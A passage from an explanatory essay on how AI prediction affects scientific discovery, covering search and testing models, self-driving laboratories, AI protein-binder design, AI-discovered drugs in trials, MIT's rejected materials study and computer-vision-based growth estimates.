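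The model implies that laboratories will explore too little when others can use their data. Moving from the old list to the better one is worth 0.145 to a laboratory. Suppose this takes five exploratory tests, which cost 0.20 in total and have no chance of finding a drug themselves. A laboratory with only one project would not run them. If ten laboratories with similar projects could all use the results, the combined gain would be 1.45, more than seven times the cost, but each laboratory would rather wait for another to pay for the tests.

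A company large enough to have two such projects would gain 0.29 from the tests, so it would find them worthwhile. But it would also have good reason to keep the results secret, and other laboratories would then have to repeat the tests to get the results or do without them. Agrawal and colleagues recommend public subsidies for research that explores the design space.

A predictor must be trained on failures as well as successes, but journals mostly publish successes, and failed experiments usually stay in laboratory notebooks. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal and colleagues worry that profit-maximising firms will concentrate on the data-rich parts of the design space, adding still more data there. They don't estimate the loss from neglecting the rest, and a few large public datasets in the right areas might remove much of it. But the bias fairly clearly favours data-rich areas, and better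 AI could strengthen it by making work there more profitable.

### The Hassabis hypothesis

The main testable prediction of the model is that access to AI predictors will increase discovery. Agrawal and colleagues call this the Hassabis hypothesis, after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He named three requirements for a scientific problem to suit AI, and they add a fourth:

- The problem involves a combinatorial search space too large to search exhaustively.
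- There is a clear objective on which to train the predictor.
- There are enough data for training, or researchers can simulate them.
- The existing ways of predicting which designs will work are poor.

The hypothesis is that many problems meet these conditions, and that people cannot solve them by other means.

The fourth condition matters because the gain from AI depends on how much its ranking improves on the one researchers would have without it. If theory already puts the right candidate near the top, AI can add little. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is why the biggest opportunities are in biology. Physicists in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries developed theories that predict very well what will work, but biologists have nothing comparable for problems such as predicting how a new protein will behave. Chemistry is in between, because the physical theory exists but applying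 it to a vast number of molecules takes too much computation.

Their leading example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. They call it a proof of concept, and in 2023 they left open whether it would prove "a fluke or a harbinger". One program isn't enough to show how many problems are suitable, but economists have since measured AlphaFold's effect on biologists' research.

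The hypothesis is hard to test in its general form. The conditions select problems on which AI should do well, so success on them is not very surprising, and "many" is not quantified. A more useful test is probably whether AI helps least where the conditions do not hold. For example, it should help little in a field where theory already predicts well, even if data are plentiful.

The third condition favours subjects that researchers have already studied. Simulation can get around this, but only where scientists understand a system well enough to simulate it.

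### Wrong probabilities, fixed spaces and false positives

The calculations so far treat the probabilities on the list as correct. Suppose an AI program produces the better list, but the true probabilities are half those listed. The laboratory still runs up to three tests, but its chance of a discovery is only 17.9 per cent and its expected profit is 0.070. Both are lower than with the old predictor, if the old predictor's probabilities were right. The AI's probabilities need to be accurate as well as correctly ordered, because the laboratory also uses them to decide when to stop testing.

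When a laboratory picks the candidates with the highest estimates out of a billion, those estimates tend to be too high unless the program has corrected for this bias.

Similar candidates cause another problem. If two unrelated molecules each have a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36 per cent. If they are near-copies that succeed or fail together, it is still 20 per cent. Weitzman assumed that the contents of each box are independent, and warned that the best strategy could otherwise be very complicated. Agrawal and colleagues assume that results are related, since AI can learn to predict only if similar designs tend to have similar results. Their formulas still hold if the laboratory updates the probabilities and re-ranks the remaining candidates after each failure. A laboratory that kept to the original order could waste money on a string of near-copies.

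A fixed design space is a reasonable assumption for a chemist looking for a molecule to bind to a known protein, but it means that someone has already chosen the disease, the protein and the kind of drug. The ranked list therefore helps explain which molecule a laboratory tests, but not why it is studying that disease, except in the extension with rivals. The list also excludes other kinds of treatment, such as vaccines, however accurately the predictor ranks small molecules.

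Stopping at the first success suits some projects better than others. Olszewski and Weber point out in *A More General Pandora Rule?* that Weitzman's solution does not cover cases where the payoff depends on everything the searcher finds, not just the best item. For example, a drug company may want a backup in case its first drug proves toxic.

Finally, the basic model has no false positives, so a candidate that passes the test always works. Agrawal and colleagues say that they could relax this by letting a fixed share of the candidates that pass fail on the market, and raising the payoff from a true success to compensate. But that share would rise further down the list. Suppose the test wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad candidates and never rejects a good one. If each candidate has a 20 per cent chance of working, about 17 per cent of those that pass are bad, but if each has a 4 per cent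 chance, the figure is about 55 per cent. Imperfect tests therefore make low-ranked candidates much less attractive than the model implies. Good prediction also has a benefit that the model omits, since a laboratory that tests better candidates will have fewer false positives.

### Screening before the final test

Real drug and materials projects rarely go straight from a prediction to a decisive test. *Superhuman Science* adds cheaper and less reliable screens in between, and the laboratory can abandon a candidate after a bad result. With one screen and one final test, a candidate is worth entering if its probability is at least:

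(c₁ + y × c₂) ÷ [(1 − x) × (1 − c₂) + y × c₂]

Here c₁ is the cost of the screen, c₂ is the cost of the final test, x is the share of good candidates that the screen wrongly rejects, and y is the share of bad ones that it wrongly passes. The numerator is the cost of trying a bad candidate, because the laboratory always pays for the screen and also pays for the final test if the screen passes the candidate.

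Suppose that the final test still costs 0.04, and that a screen costs 0.01, rejects 10 per cent of good candidates and passes 20 per cent of bad ones. The screen lowers the threshold from 4 per cent to 2.1 per cent, so the four candidates on the top-heavy list with a 3.5 per cent chance of success become worth screening. If the laboratory tests the best candidate directly and screens these four, its chance of a discovery rises from 20 per cent to 29.6 per cent. A cheap screen can therefore undo the early stopping that a sharper predictor causes.

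A poor screen raises the threshold, to 4.9 per cent if it rejects 30 per cent of good candidates and passes 60 per cent of bad ones. The laboratory would do better to skip the screen, but regulators may require it. High costs and unreliable screens both reduce the number of candidates that enter the pipeline.

Agrawal and colleagues also find that better prediction leads to more testing if a laboratory profits from every success and not only the first. This result relies on a convenient S-shaped curve for the ranked probabilities, which they concede real rankings need not follow. The top-heavy list doesn't follow it, and its number of candidates worth testing falls from five to one even if every success counts. If the laboratory needs only one success and must choose all its tests in advance, they find that better prediction can raise or lower the number of tests.

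When every success counts, expensive tests and unreliable screens also reduce the gain from better prediction, and might discourage a laboratory from buying an AI predictor. AI itself could help remove these obstacles, for example by predicting toxicity early enough for a company to drop a toxic drug before animal trials. Good enough predictions might replace some screens entirely, although regulators would have to agree.

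## Testing as the limit: drug, materials and robotic laboratories

In the calculations so far, a test costs money but takes no time. But it may take days to learn whether a molecule binds to a protein, and years to learn whether it helps patients. Agrawal and colleagues add time to their model in the second half of the 2023 paper. They ask when a laboratory should test candidates one after another or all at once, and what it would gain from faster tests.

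The better list from the earlier example is enough to show the answers. Its first three candidates have success probabilities of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.06. Each test costs 0.04, and the remaining candidates are not worth testing.

### One after another or all at once

A laboratory that tests in sequence stops at the first success, so it runs 2.5 tests on average and makes an average profit of 0.238. A laboratory that tests in parallel pays for all three tests before it sees any result. It has the same 33.8 per cent chance of a discovery but always spends 0.12, so its average profit is 0.218. The sequential laboratory makes 0.020 more because it runs half a test fewer on average.

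A parallel laboratory should also test fewer candidates. A candidate in a batch adds a discovery only if every candidate ranked above it fails, so it belongs in the batch only if S(z − 1) × q_z is at least c, whereas in sequential testing q_z alone has to be at least c. With the old predictor from the same example, a parallel laboratory tests four candidates and has a 23.6 per cent chance of a discovery, compared with up to five candidates and 26.7 per cent for a sequential one.

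Testing in sequence also lets a laboratory re-rank the remaining candidates after each failure, which it can't usefully do in parallel testing because it has already paid to test them all. These profits don't include that advantage.

Delay favours parallel testing. Let d be the value today of 1 received after one test period, so that with d at 0.8 the laboratory loses a fifth of the value for every period it waits. The whole parallel batch finishes after one period, but the second test in a sequence finishes after two and the third after three:

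sequential profit = 0.160 × d + 0.064 × d² + 0.014 × d³

parallel profit = 0.218 × d

The numbers in the first line are the three candidates' contributions to the undiscounted profit of 0.238.

| Discount factor (d) | Sequential | Parallel | First two together, then the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.238 | 0.218 | 0.230 |
| 0.8 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.182 |
| 0.7 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.158 |

Without discounting, sequence wins. At 0.8 the two methods nearly tie, and at 0.7 parallel testing wins. The crossover is at about 0.78. For a laboratory that values money a year from now at 90 per cent of money today, that corresponds to a test lasting about 2.4 years. (The formulas treat the laboratory as paying for each test when it ends. If it pays at the start, the crossover moves only to about 0.75.)

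Agrawal and colleagues compare only the two extremes, but a laboratory can also test in batches. The last column of the table shows the profit from testing the first two candidates together and the third only if both fail. When d is 0.8 or 0.7, this earns more than either extreme. For this list, testing one candidate at a time is best only when d is above about 0.90, which at the same annual rate means tests of up to a year. Testing all three at once is best only when d is below 0.16, which means tests of more than 17 years. Slow tests do favour parallel testing, but the choice is much less stark when batches are allowed.

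### Why a laboratory can stay slow

Laboratories can pay for faster testing, for example by buying robots or better instruments. Agrawal and colleagues assume that each further cut in testing time costs more than the last, and find that speed is worth more to a sequential laboratory because its delays add up. Suppose d is 0.70 and new equipment would halve the length of a test, raising d to 0.84.

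| | Slow tests (d = 0.70) | Fast tests (d = 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.153 | 0.183 |
| Sequential | 0.148 | 0.187 |

A laboratory that tests slowly and in parallel would lose 0.005 if it only switched to testing in sequence, gain 0.030 if it only adopted the faster equipment, and gain 0.034 if it did both. If the equipment costs 0.032, either change alone would leave the laboratory worse off, but making both would leave it 0.002 better off.

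A manager who considered both changes together would make them, so these figures alone don't explain why a laboratory would fail to do so. The explanation Agrawal and colleagues give is that the changes are hard to coordinate. New equipment brings gains only if the laboratory also changes its schedules and data handling, and different people may control each of these. Agrawal and colleagues compare this with electricity, which brought factories large gains only after owners replaced buildings designed around one central power source with layouts that gave each area its own.

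Even a well-managed laboratory can stay slow because it does not profit from spillovers, the benefits its work brings to others. If the equipment cost 0.036, the laboratory would lose by buying it, however useful the extra data might be elsewhere. A success in one field can also show researchers in another how to attack a similar problem. These spillovers seem a better argument for public subsidy than the coordination problem, which a company already has a strong incentive to solve.

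Better prediction makes fast testing more valuable. Moving from slow parallel to fast sequential testing would gain the laboratory 0.014 with the old predictor and 0.034 with the better one, so equipment that costs 0.032 would be worth buying only with the better predictor. Faster testing also makes better prediction more valuable, since replacing the old predictor is worth 0.100 to the slow parallel laboratory and 0.120 to the fast sequential one. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as a possible "flywheel", in which investment in AI leads to investment in testing and then to more investment in AI.

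They also think that better AI might be enough to move laboratories from parallel to sequential testing. The example only partly supports this. The crossover between the two methods is at about 0.78 with either list, so a better predictor hardly changes which method is best at a given speed. It encourages sequential testing by making faster tests worth paying for.

If laboratories do not speed up their tests, slow or costly testing will limit total output however fast the other steps become. Economists have general models of such bottlenecks, but tests vary so much in length and cost between fields that laboratories are a better place to start.

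### Robots that choose the next experiment

A self-driving laboratory is the most extreme form of fast sequential testing. An AI system proposes an experiment, robots run it, and the AI system uses the result to propose the next one. Agrawal and colleagues describe the complete version as a combination of fast sequential testing, a good predictor, and feedback from each test to the predictor. They note that in 2023 the Canadian government gave one of the largest research grants in its history to laboratories of this kind. Much of the interest comes from materials science, where a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years of research to reach the market.

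OpenAI connected its GPT-5 language model to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. According to Machine Herald's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks Build an Autonomous Lab* (2026), an AI-written news report, the system ran 36,000 reactions in six months, or about 200 a day, and the cost of a gram of protein fell from $698 to $422.

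The Decoder reports that DNA and cell lysate, the contents of broken-open cells, now account for more than 90 per cent of the cost of a reaction. Cheaper versions of the other ingredients would save little, so the way to cut costs is to get more protein from the same lysate and DNA. GPT-5 found that HEPES, an inexpensive chemical that keeps acidity stable, had a surprisingly large effect on the yield. Only two of the 480 plates of reactions it designed had fundamental flaws.

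OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies iteration as the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and presents autonomous laboratories as a way to remove it. The experiment supports this for one kind of problem, in which reactions are quick, robots can run many at once, and the yield is a number that needs little interpretation. Every result is also useful, because the aim is to keep improving a recipe, not to stop at a first success. But the system worked on a single protein, and people still had to intervene at times. The 40 per cent saving also doesn't show how much the language model contributed, because a simpler optimisation program with the same robots and 36,000 reactions might have achieved a good part of it.

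AI can also improve the tests themselves. With the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 revise a procedure for molecular cloning, which biologists use to copy chosen pieces of DNA. Over several rounds of experiments, the model introduced a new mechanism that made the procedure 79 times as efficient. Biologists need cloning to build the large collections of variants that they screen in protein engineering, so more efficient cloning could make many later experiments cheaper. However, this result covers one procedure in one simple system and doesn't show that AI can speed up biology in general. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), AI has progressed more slowly in biology than in mathematics and physics because biology depends on laboratory work.

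It can be harder to establish whether a robot has made anything new than to measure how fast it works. The best-known case is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. Its developers reported in 2023 that it had produced 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent. Chemists at other universities re-examined the X-ray data and argued that the A-Lab had made no new materials, and that many of the supposed discoveries were known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the computer predictions had assumed. If the critics are right, the robots were fast enough, and the weak step was identifying what they had made. In terms of the model, the final test had a high rate of false positives, so running it faster would also produce false discoveries at a higher rate.

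Self-driving laboratories are closer to automation than to augmentation. Agrawal and colleagues expect them to threaten the jobs of people who run tests and chemists who choose what to test, but to raise demand for people who understand both AI and chemistry.

### Protein design and the falling number of tests

Protein design shows most clearly how much testing researchers can avoid when predictions improve. The usual task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein. Binders are useful because many drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking it or changing its behaviour. The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind.

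Early design campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find proteins that bind to a target, while recent methods need tens or hundreds, according to Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*. Shanehsazzadeh works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and tested whether Claude could run a whole campaign. Claude received the name of each target and a 16,000-word protocol, chose where on the target to bind, ran specialised open-source design programs, and returned 30 ranked designs after 24 to 48 hours. Two outside laboratories made the proteins and measured binding without knowing which model had designed them or how Claude had ranked them.

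In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2, worked out the three-dimensional shapes of small binders itself, using reasoning and ordinary computer code. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that the model still relied on specialised biology programs, one to supply the amino-acid sequences and two to filter the candidates before the laboratory made any.

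| Designs | Number that bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion, a specialised program, in its original paper | – | 19% |
| Public dataset covering 13 targets | 391 of 3,532 | 11% |
| Open competition on the protein RBX1 | 9 of 245 | 4% |
| Claude on RBX1 | 28 of 90 | 31% |
| Claude on 15 targets | 354 of 1,320 | 27% |
| GPT-6.2 on five targets | 35 of 322 | 11% |

The RFdiffusion figure comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), and the figures for the public dataset and the competition come from Shanehsazzadeh. OpenAI's 11 per cent is therefore about average for the field and well below the best, though still striking for a model that was not built for biology. Some methods do much better on particular kinds of molecule. *Latent-X* (Latent Labs Team, 2025) reported hit rates above 90 per cent for macrocyclic peptides, which are small ring-shaped chains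 of amino acids, after testing only 30 to 100 designs per target.

These rates are not strictly comparable, because the researchers chose different targets and tests. Success depended heavily on the target. Of GPT-6.2's 35 binders, 18 attached to the protein IL-17A and only one to TrkA. Claude found no binder for the protein MBP. If each design had an independent 27 per cent chance of binding, the probability of even 30 designs all failing would be less than 1 in 10,000, so designs for the same target tend to succeed or fail together.

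Hit rates also depend on how ambitious the design is. OpenAI used its models to rewrite the binding parts of antibodies that already worked, and about two-thirds of the variants bound in each of two experiments (128 of 182 and 179 of 272). A laboratory that cared only about its hit rate would mostly redesign existing proteins and design few from scratch.

Higher hit rates still greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. At a hit rate of one in 10,000, a laboratory testing in sequence needs about 10,000 tests to find a binder. At 11 per cent it needs about nine, and at 27 per cent about four. Most of the saving, the drop from thousands of tests to nine, came before the general-purpose models arrived.

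Ranking the designs also helps. Of the designs Claude ranked first for each target, 49 per cent bound, compared with 27 per cent of all its designs. A laboratory could therefore test only the top design for each target and find a binder about half the time. Shanehsazzadeh's laboratories tested every design, which makes sense when the purpose is to measure a method or when testing a batch takes little longer than testing one design.

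More computing appears to have raised the hit rate as well. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model worked on 14 targets at once with a computing budget of $50,000, about $3,600 per target, 26.7 per cent of its designs bound. When it worked on one target at a time, with $10,000 and a day for each, 35.1 per cent bound. The two sets of targets differed slightly, and working on one target at a time may have helped in other ways. But the result fits the idea that a laboratory can replace some testing with computation.

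Binding is only the first of many tests. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on its proteins' binding strength, potency or toxicity. Shanehsazzadeh did measure binding strength, and the best Claude design for RBX1 bound more than ten times as tightly as the winner of the open competition. Even a protein that binds very tightly may do nothing useful in the body, and finding that out takes much longer than measuring binding.

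### AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

Clinical trials are the slow end of testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides them into three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises:

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
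| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

A drug candidate can easily spend three or four years in trials. At the discount rate used earlier, that is much too long for testing one drug at a time to be worthwhile, so a company with several promising candidates has good reason to put more than one into trials at once.

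As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the agency expects to decide in early 2027. Whether AI discovered zasocitinib is disputed, because Nimbus, which developed the molecule, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. No agreed standard defines an "AI-discovered" drug, and a company can use the label whether AI found the target, designed the molecule or predicted how it would behave.

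Few AI-discovered drugs have reached clinical trials. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that the ones that have tend to do better in phase 1 than traditional drugs, but that this advantage might not last into later phases. Prominent failures include a drug that Verge Genomics identified using AI for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The drug did not get past an early trial.

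An advantage in phase 1 alone would be a fairly modest achievement. At the FDA's usual rates, about 6 per cent of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. For each success, about 16 drugs enter phase 1, 11 enter phase 2, and three or four enter phase 3. Suppose AI raised the pass rate in phase 1 to 90 per cent and changed nothing else. Companies would then need 12 drugs in phase 1 for each success, but still 11 in phase 2 and three or four in phase 3. They would save only some phase 1 trials, which are the smallest and shortest. Raising the pass rate in phase 2 from a third to a half would save more trials, because only about seven drugs would need to enter phase 2 for each success.

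We might also expect AI to help more in phase 1 than in phase 2, because safety and dose depend largely on properties of the molecule, such as toxicity, and chemists have data on many molecules from which a program can learn. Phase 2 is usually the first serious test of whether acting on the chosen protein helps people with the disease. A program that designs an excellent molecule for the wrong protein will produce a safe drug that doesn't work. AI can also help choose the protein, but it has much less data to learn from, because only a limited number of drugs have been tested against each disease.

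The phase 1 advantage could also reflect which drugs companies choose to develop. A company with a new design method might try it first on a protein that other drugs already target safely. Its drugs would then do well in phase 1 even if the method did nothing to improve them.

AI has most clearly shortened the search for a molecule that binds, which now takes tens of designs instead of thousands. According to Bilodeau, the whole process of drug development can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. A faster search lets every later step start sooner, but it doesn't shorten the trials, which are long partly because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. AI could speed up trials in other ways, such as by helping companies find suitable patients. It could also save time if better candidate drugs meant fewer failed trials before a successful one.

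### The materials study that MIT rejected

For several months, economists appeared to have much better evidence about AI in industrial research. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large US company that had given a new AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists, in random order. According to the abstract, as reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution, scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, patent filings rose by 39 per cent, and product innovation rose by 17 per cent.

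The paper seemed to answer nearly every question the theory raises. Random assignment would have separated the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who chose to use it and those who did not. The paper reported outcomes from the laboratory through to finished products, and the gain shrank along the way, as one would expect if testing and development were holding it back. It also reported that the output of the best scientists nearly doubled while the bottom third gained little, because the best could tell which of the program's suggestions were worth testing and the others wasted effort on false positives. In addition, it reported that 82 per cent of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

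MIT publicly rejected the paper on 16 May 2025, saying in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. Its Committee on Discipline had conducted a confidential review after receiving allegations about the paper. MIT had told the author to ask the preprint server to withdraw it, and when he did not, MIT asked the server to mark it as withdrawn. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which he had submitted the paper. The author was no longer at MIT.

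The statement does not explain what was wrong with the data, and MIT said that student privacy laws prevented it from disclosing the outcome of the review. Readers therefore cannot tell from the statement whether any part of the study was sound. It is safest to use none of the numbers, including those that fit the theory.

Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had praised the paper and were thanked in a footnote to it. In the same statement, they said they had developed concerns over time and taken them to the university, which began its review in early February. According to Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study*, an outside computer scientist had raised doubts first. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper, though not published in a refereed journal, was already affecting discussions and projections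 of AI's effects on science.

Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, among the bodies that had referred to the paper. *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* had cited it, and Futurism reports that *Nature* and *The Atlantic* also covered it. The technology site The Decoder had written up the original findings and later reported MIT's decision. The paper probably spread quickly in part because its precise figures roughly matched what economists expected from their models.

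Without it, the evidence on industrial laboratories is much thinner. The experiments by OpenAI and Anthropic show what an AI system can do on a well-defined laboratory task. A considerable strength of Anthropic's is that outside laboratories measured every design and the company released the data. But neither experiment compared a company's scientists with and without AI, and neither followed discoveries through to products. The drug pipeline comes from real companies and will in time lead to products, but the companies choose where to use AI, and the number of drugs is small. There is good evidence that AI can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find a protein that binds. Economists have no reliable figure to replace the 44 per cent as an estimate of AI's effect on everything a research department produces in a year.

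## Computing power as research capital: estimates from computer vision

Economists can also estimate the size of AI's effect indirectly, by measuring how much AI-based research depends on equipment and putting the result into a growth model. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) did this for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They concluded that US productivity growth could roughly double if the rest of science came to depend on computing to the same extent. *Research Policy* published the work in 2024 (Research Professional News, *AI can produce huge benefits in R&D efficiency, finds study*, 2024).

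### Equipment can grow faster than the workforce

A country that becomes richer can buy more computers within a year or two, but it can't raise the number of scientists nearly as fast. If research comes to depend more on computing, the extra computers make each scientist more productive, the new ideas raise incomes, and people invest part of the extra income in more computers.

Besiroglu and colleagues add equipment to Charles Jones's version of the knowledge production function:

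new ideas per year = B × K^β × S^γ × A^θ

K is research equipment, B is a general productivity term, and S and A are researchers and ideas as before. The exponents are again elasticities. (θ here is Charles Jones's φ, and has nothing to do with the θ that measures search in the model by Agrawal and colleagues.) In the long run the idea stock grows at the rate

g = n × (β + γ) ÷ (1 − β − θ)

where n is the growth rate of the population, and so of the scientific workforce. The formula follows from two conditions. For growth to be steady, the flow of new ideas must grow as fast as the stock, so g = β × (growth of equipment) + γ × n + θ × g. And because people invest a fixed share of output, equipment grows as fast as output, at g + n. Substituting the second into the first gives the formula.

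Suppose θ is 0.5 and γ is 0.4. With β at 0.05, ideas grow at the same rate as the population. With β at 0.15, they grow 1.57 times as fast as the population. They would grow only 1.4 times as fast if equipment kept growing at its old rate, and the remaining increase comes from the extra investment that faster growth makes possible. Raising γ by 0.10 instead, with β still at 0.05, would make ideas grow only 1.22 times as fast as the population, because the number of scientists grows at the population growth rate, n, regardless of income.

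Population growth still determines the long-run growth rate in this model. If n is zero, growth falls to zero over time whatever the value of β, as long as β + θ is less than one. If the sum reaches one, growth accelerates without limit.

### Measuring computing and talent

To estimate β and γ, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 151 vision models published between 2012 and 2021. Each model did one of two standard tasks. Image classification models assign each picture in the ImageNet dataset to one of 1,000 categories. Object detection models find and label the separate objects in scenes from the COCO dataset.

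Besiroglu and colleagues measure each model's contribution as its improvement over the typical model that papers of the time used as a baseline. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they convert it into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Going from 80 to 84 per cent accuracy raises the odds from 4 to 5.25, and going from 90 to 92 per cent raises them from 9 to 11.5. Both steps raise the odds by about 30 per cent, so they count as nearly equal.

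The researchers used each paper's details to estimate computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run. Human capital, the combined skill of the scientists, was harder to measure. The researchers trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict how often a paper would be cited and the quality of the journal that would publish it. The network compressed facts about the paper's authors, such as their past publications, citations and the funding of their institutions, into a single number that predicted both outcomes. On papers not used in training, this number explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in those outcomes, four to five times as much as the usual measures.

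The preprint gives these estimates, with and without a time trend:

| | Computing (β) | Human capital (γ) | Implied capital share | Implied long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (96 models) | 0.111–0.140 | 0.246–0.350 | 29–31% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Object detection (40 models) | 0.246–0.253 | 0.319–0.352 | 41–44% | 3.1–3.9% |
| Both tasks pooled (136 models) | 0.145–0.176 | 0.278–0.298 | 34–37% | 2.1–2.4% |

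In the pooled data, using ten times as much computing power for a model was associated with an improvement about 40 to 50 per cent larger, and doubling the human capital with one 21 to 23 per cent larger.

The capital share, β ÷ (β + γ), is the fraction of its budget that a cost-minimising laboratory would spend on computing. The estimates imply shares of 29 to 44 per cent. American universities spent about 4 per cent of their direct research costs on equipment and software, and even physics and materials science reached only 15 per cent. All the estimated shares are significantly above 15 per cent, but the true gap could be smaller, because this compares the model's optimal spending for vision laboratories with actual spending by universities.

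### How the estimate becomes a doubling

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 per cent a year, against an average of 1.2 per cent from 1948 to 2021. They keep θ at 0.5 and γ at 0.4, in line with earlier studies, and set β so that the capital share matches that of computer vision, rather than putting their estimated elasticities into the formula. This makes β 0.21 to 0.24, which is higher than the value they measured. With population growth of 1 per cent, the formula then reproduces their growth figures. The measured elasticities would give only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent.

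Using only the share is defensible. If the conversion from accuracy to ideas overstates or understates both elasticities by the same factor, the error cancels in the ratio. An error in measuring human capital doesn't cancel, and Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit. If the network's measure of human capital rises only with the square root of the true value, the true γ is half the estimate, the capital share in the first pooled estimate becomes 51 per cent, and the formula gives growth of nearly 10 per cent. If the measure rises with the square instead, the share is 21 per cent and growth is 1.3 per cent. Neither case is especially likely, but they show how sensitive the result is to a quantity that nobody knows how to measure. Growth in the model becomes infinite at a share of 56 per cent.

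The effect on growth also depends on θ. Charles Jones's figures for the US economy imply a θ of about −2 if the elasticity with respect to researchers is one, and about −0.2 if it is 0.4. Increasing β from 0.05 to the computer-vision share would raise long-run growth by 57 to 69 per cent if θ is −0.2, and would more than double it if θ is 0.5.

The formula also gives the growth rate that the economy eventually reaches, but the economy approaches it very slowly. Suppose ideas are growing by 1 per cent a year when β rises from 0.05 to 0.21, and the rise does not immediately make research more productive. Growth would be 1.16 per cent after fifty years, and would take nearly two centuries to get halfway to the eventual rate of 2.1 per cent.

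Growth could rise sooner if laboratories shifted their spending towards equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that research using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as current US science and engineering. At a β of 0.21, five times as much equipment per scientist would raise the flow of ideas by about 40 per cent, and growth from 1.0 to 1.4 per cent, as soon as the equipment was in use. Over ten years that would add about 4 per cent to TFP, several times Acemoglu's bound for everything outside research. This seems a more useful reading of the paper than the doubling, though all of science would still have to make the change.

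### From image recognition to the rest of science

Benchmark scores are a doubtful measure of ideas. A team that trained somebody else's design with ten times the computing power would probably score higher, which would count as an advance under this method. Other researchers could copy the trained model, but they would learn little except that more computing power helps. In earlier work that Besiroglu and colleagues cite, computing power alone explained 71 per cent of the variation in performance on ImageNet. Part of β may therefore measure how much a product improves when a laboratory spends more on it, rather than how many new ideas the laboratory has.

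The growth calculation assumes that all research becomes as capital-intensive as computer vision. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because deep learning uses similar methods everywhere, and because performance improves with computing in a similar way for images, language and mathematics. Yet their two closely related tasks imply growth rates that differ by a factor of about two. (The difference between the capital shares is not statistically significant, which suggests that little can be concluded from 136 models.) If research moved only halfway towards the capital intensity of computer vision, with an average β of about 0.13 or 0.14, growth would rise to 1.4 to 1.5 per cent, less than half of the predicted gain.

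Vision researchers also had more than a million labelled photographs. Besiroglu and colleagues concede that computing is worth less where data are scarce, but expect laboratories to invest in simulations, sensors and faster measurement wherever the research is valuable enough. That is plausible for materials or protein binding, but much less so for clinical trials, where each data point comes from a patient.

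The study also differs from the growth model in how it treats the price of computing. The study counts operations, while in the growth model people buy equipment out of income at a constant price. If the computing that a dollar buys grew by 10 per cent a year, then by the formula, long-run growth would be 7 to 9 percentage points higher. Computing has become cheaper quickly for decades and growth has not risen by nearly that much, so the estimated elasticities probably can't hold for the whole economy over such a large increase in computing. Conversely, laboratories competing for a limited supply of chips would bid up the price and get less computing for their money.

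The regressions may also overstate the effect of computing. A manager is likely to give the largest training run to the most promising design, so some of the performance attributed to computing would be due to the design. Besiroglu and colleagues control for the scientists' track records, but not for the quality of the particular idea. Their data also include only models reported in enough detail, and they suspect this favours teams that used a lot of computing and used it well.

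Rough estimates of computing, by contrast, tend to lower β, and the human-capital estimate may include part of the effect of computing, since scientists at rich laboratories have long had more computing power. The estimates change little when Besiroglu and colleagues drop a few models at random or group the papers into periods of 6, 12 or 18 months. A few unusual models are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but these checks can't show that computing caused the improvements. An experiment that gave similar teams different computing budgets would provide far stronger evidence of that.

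### Computing and algorithms since 2021

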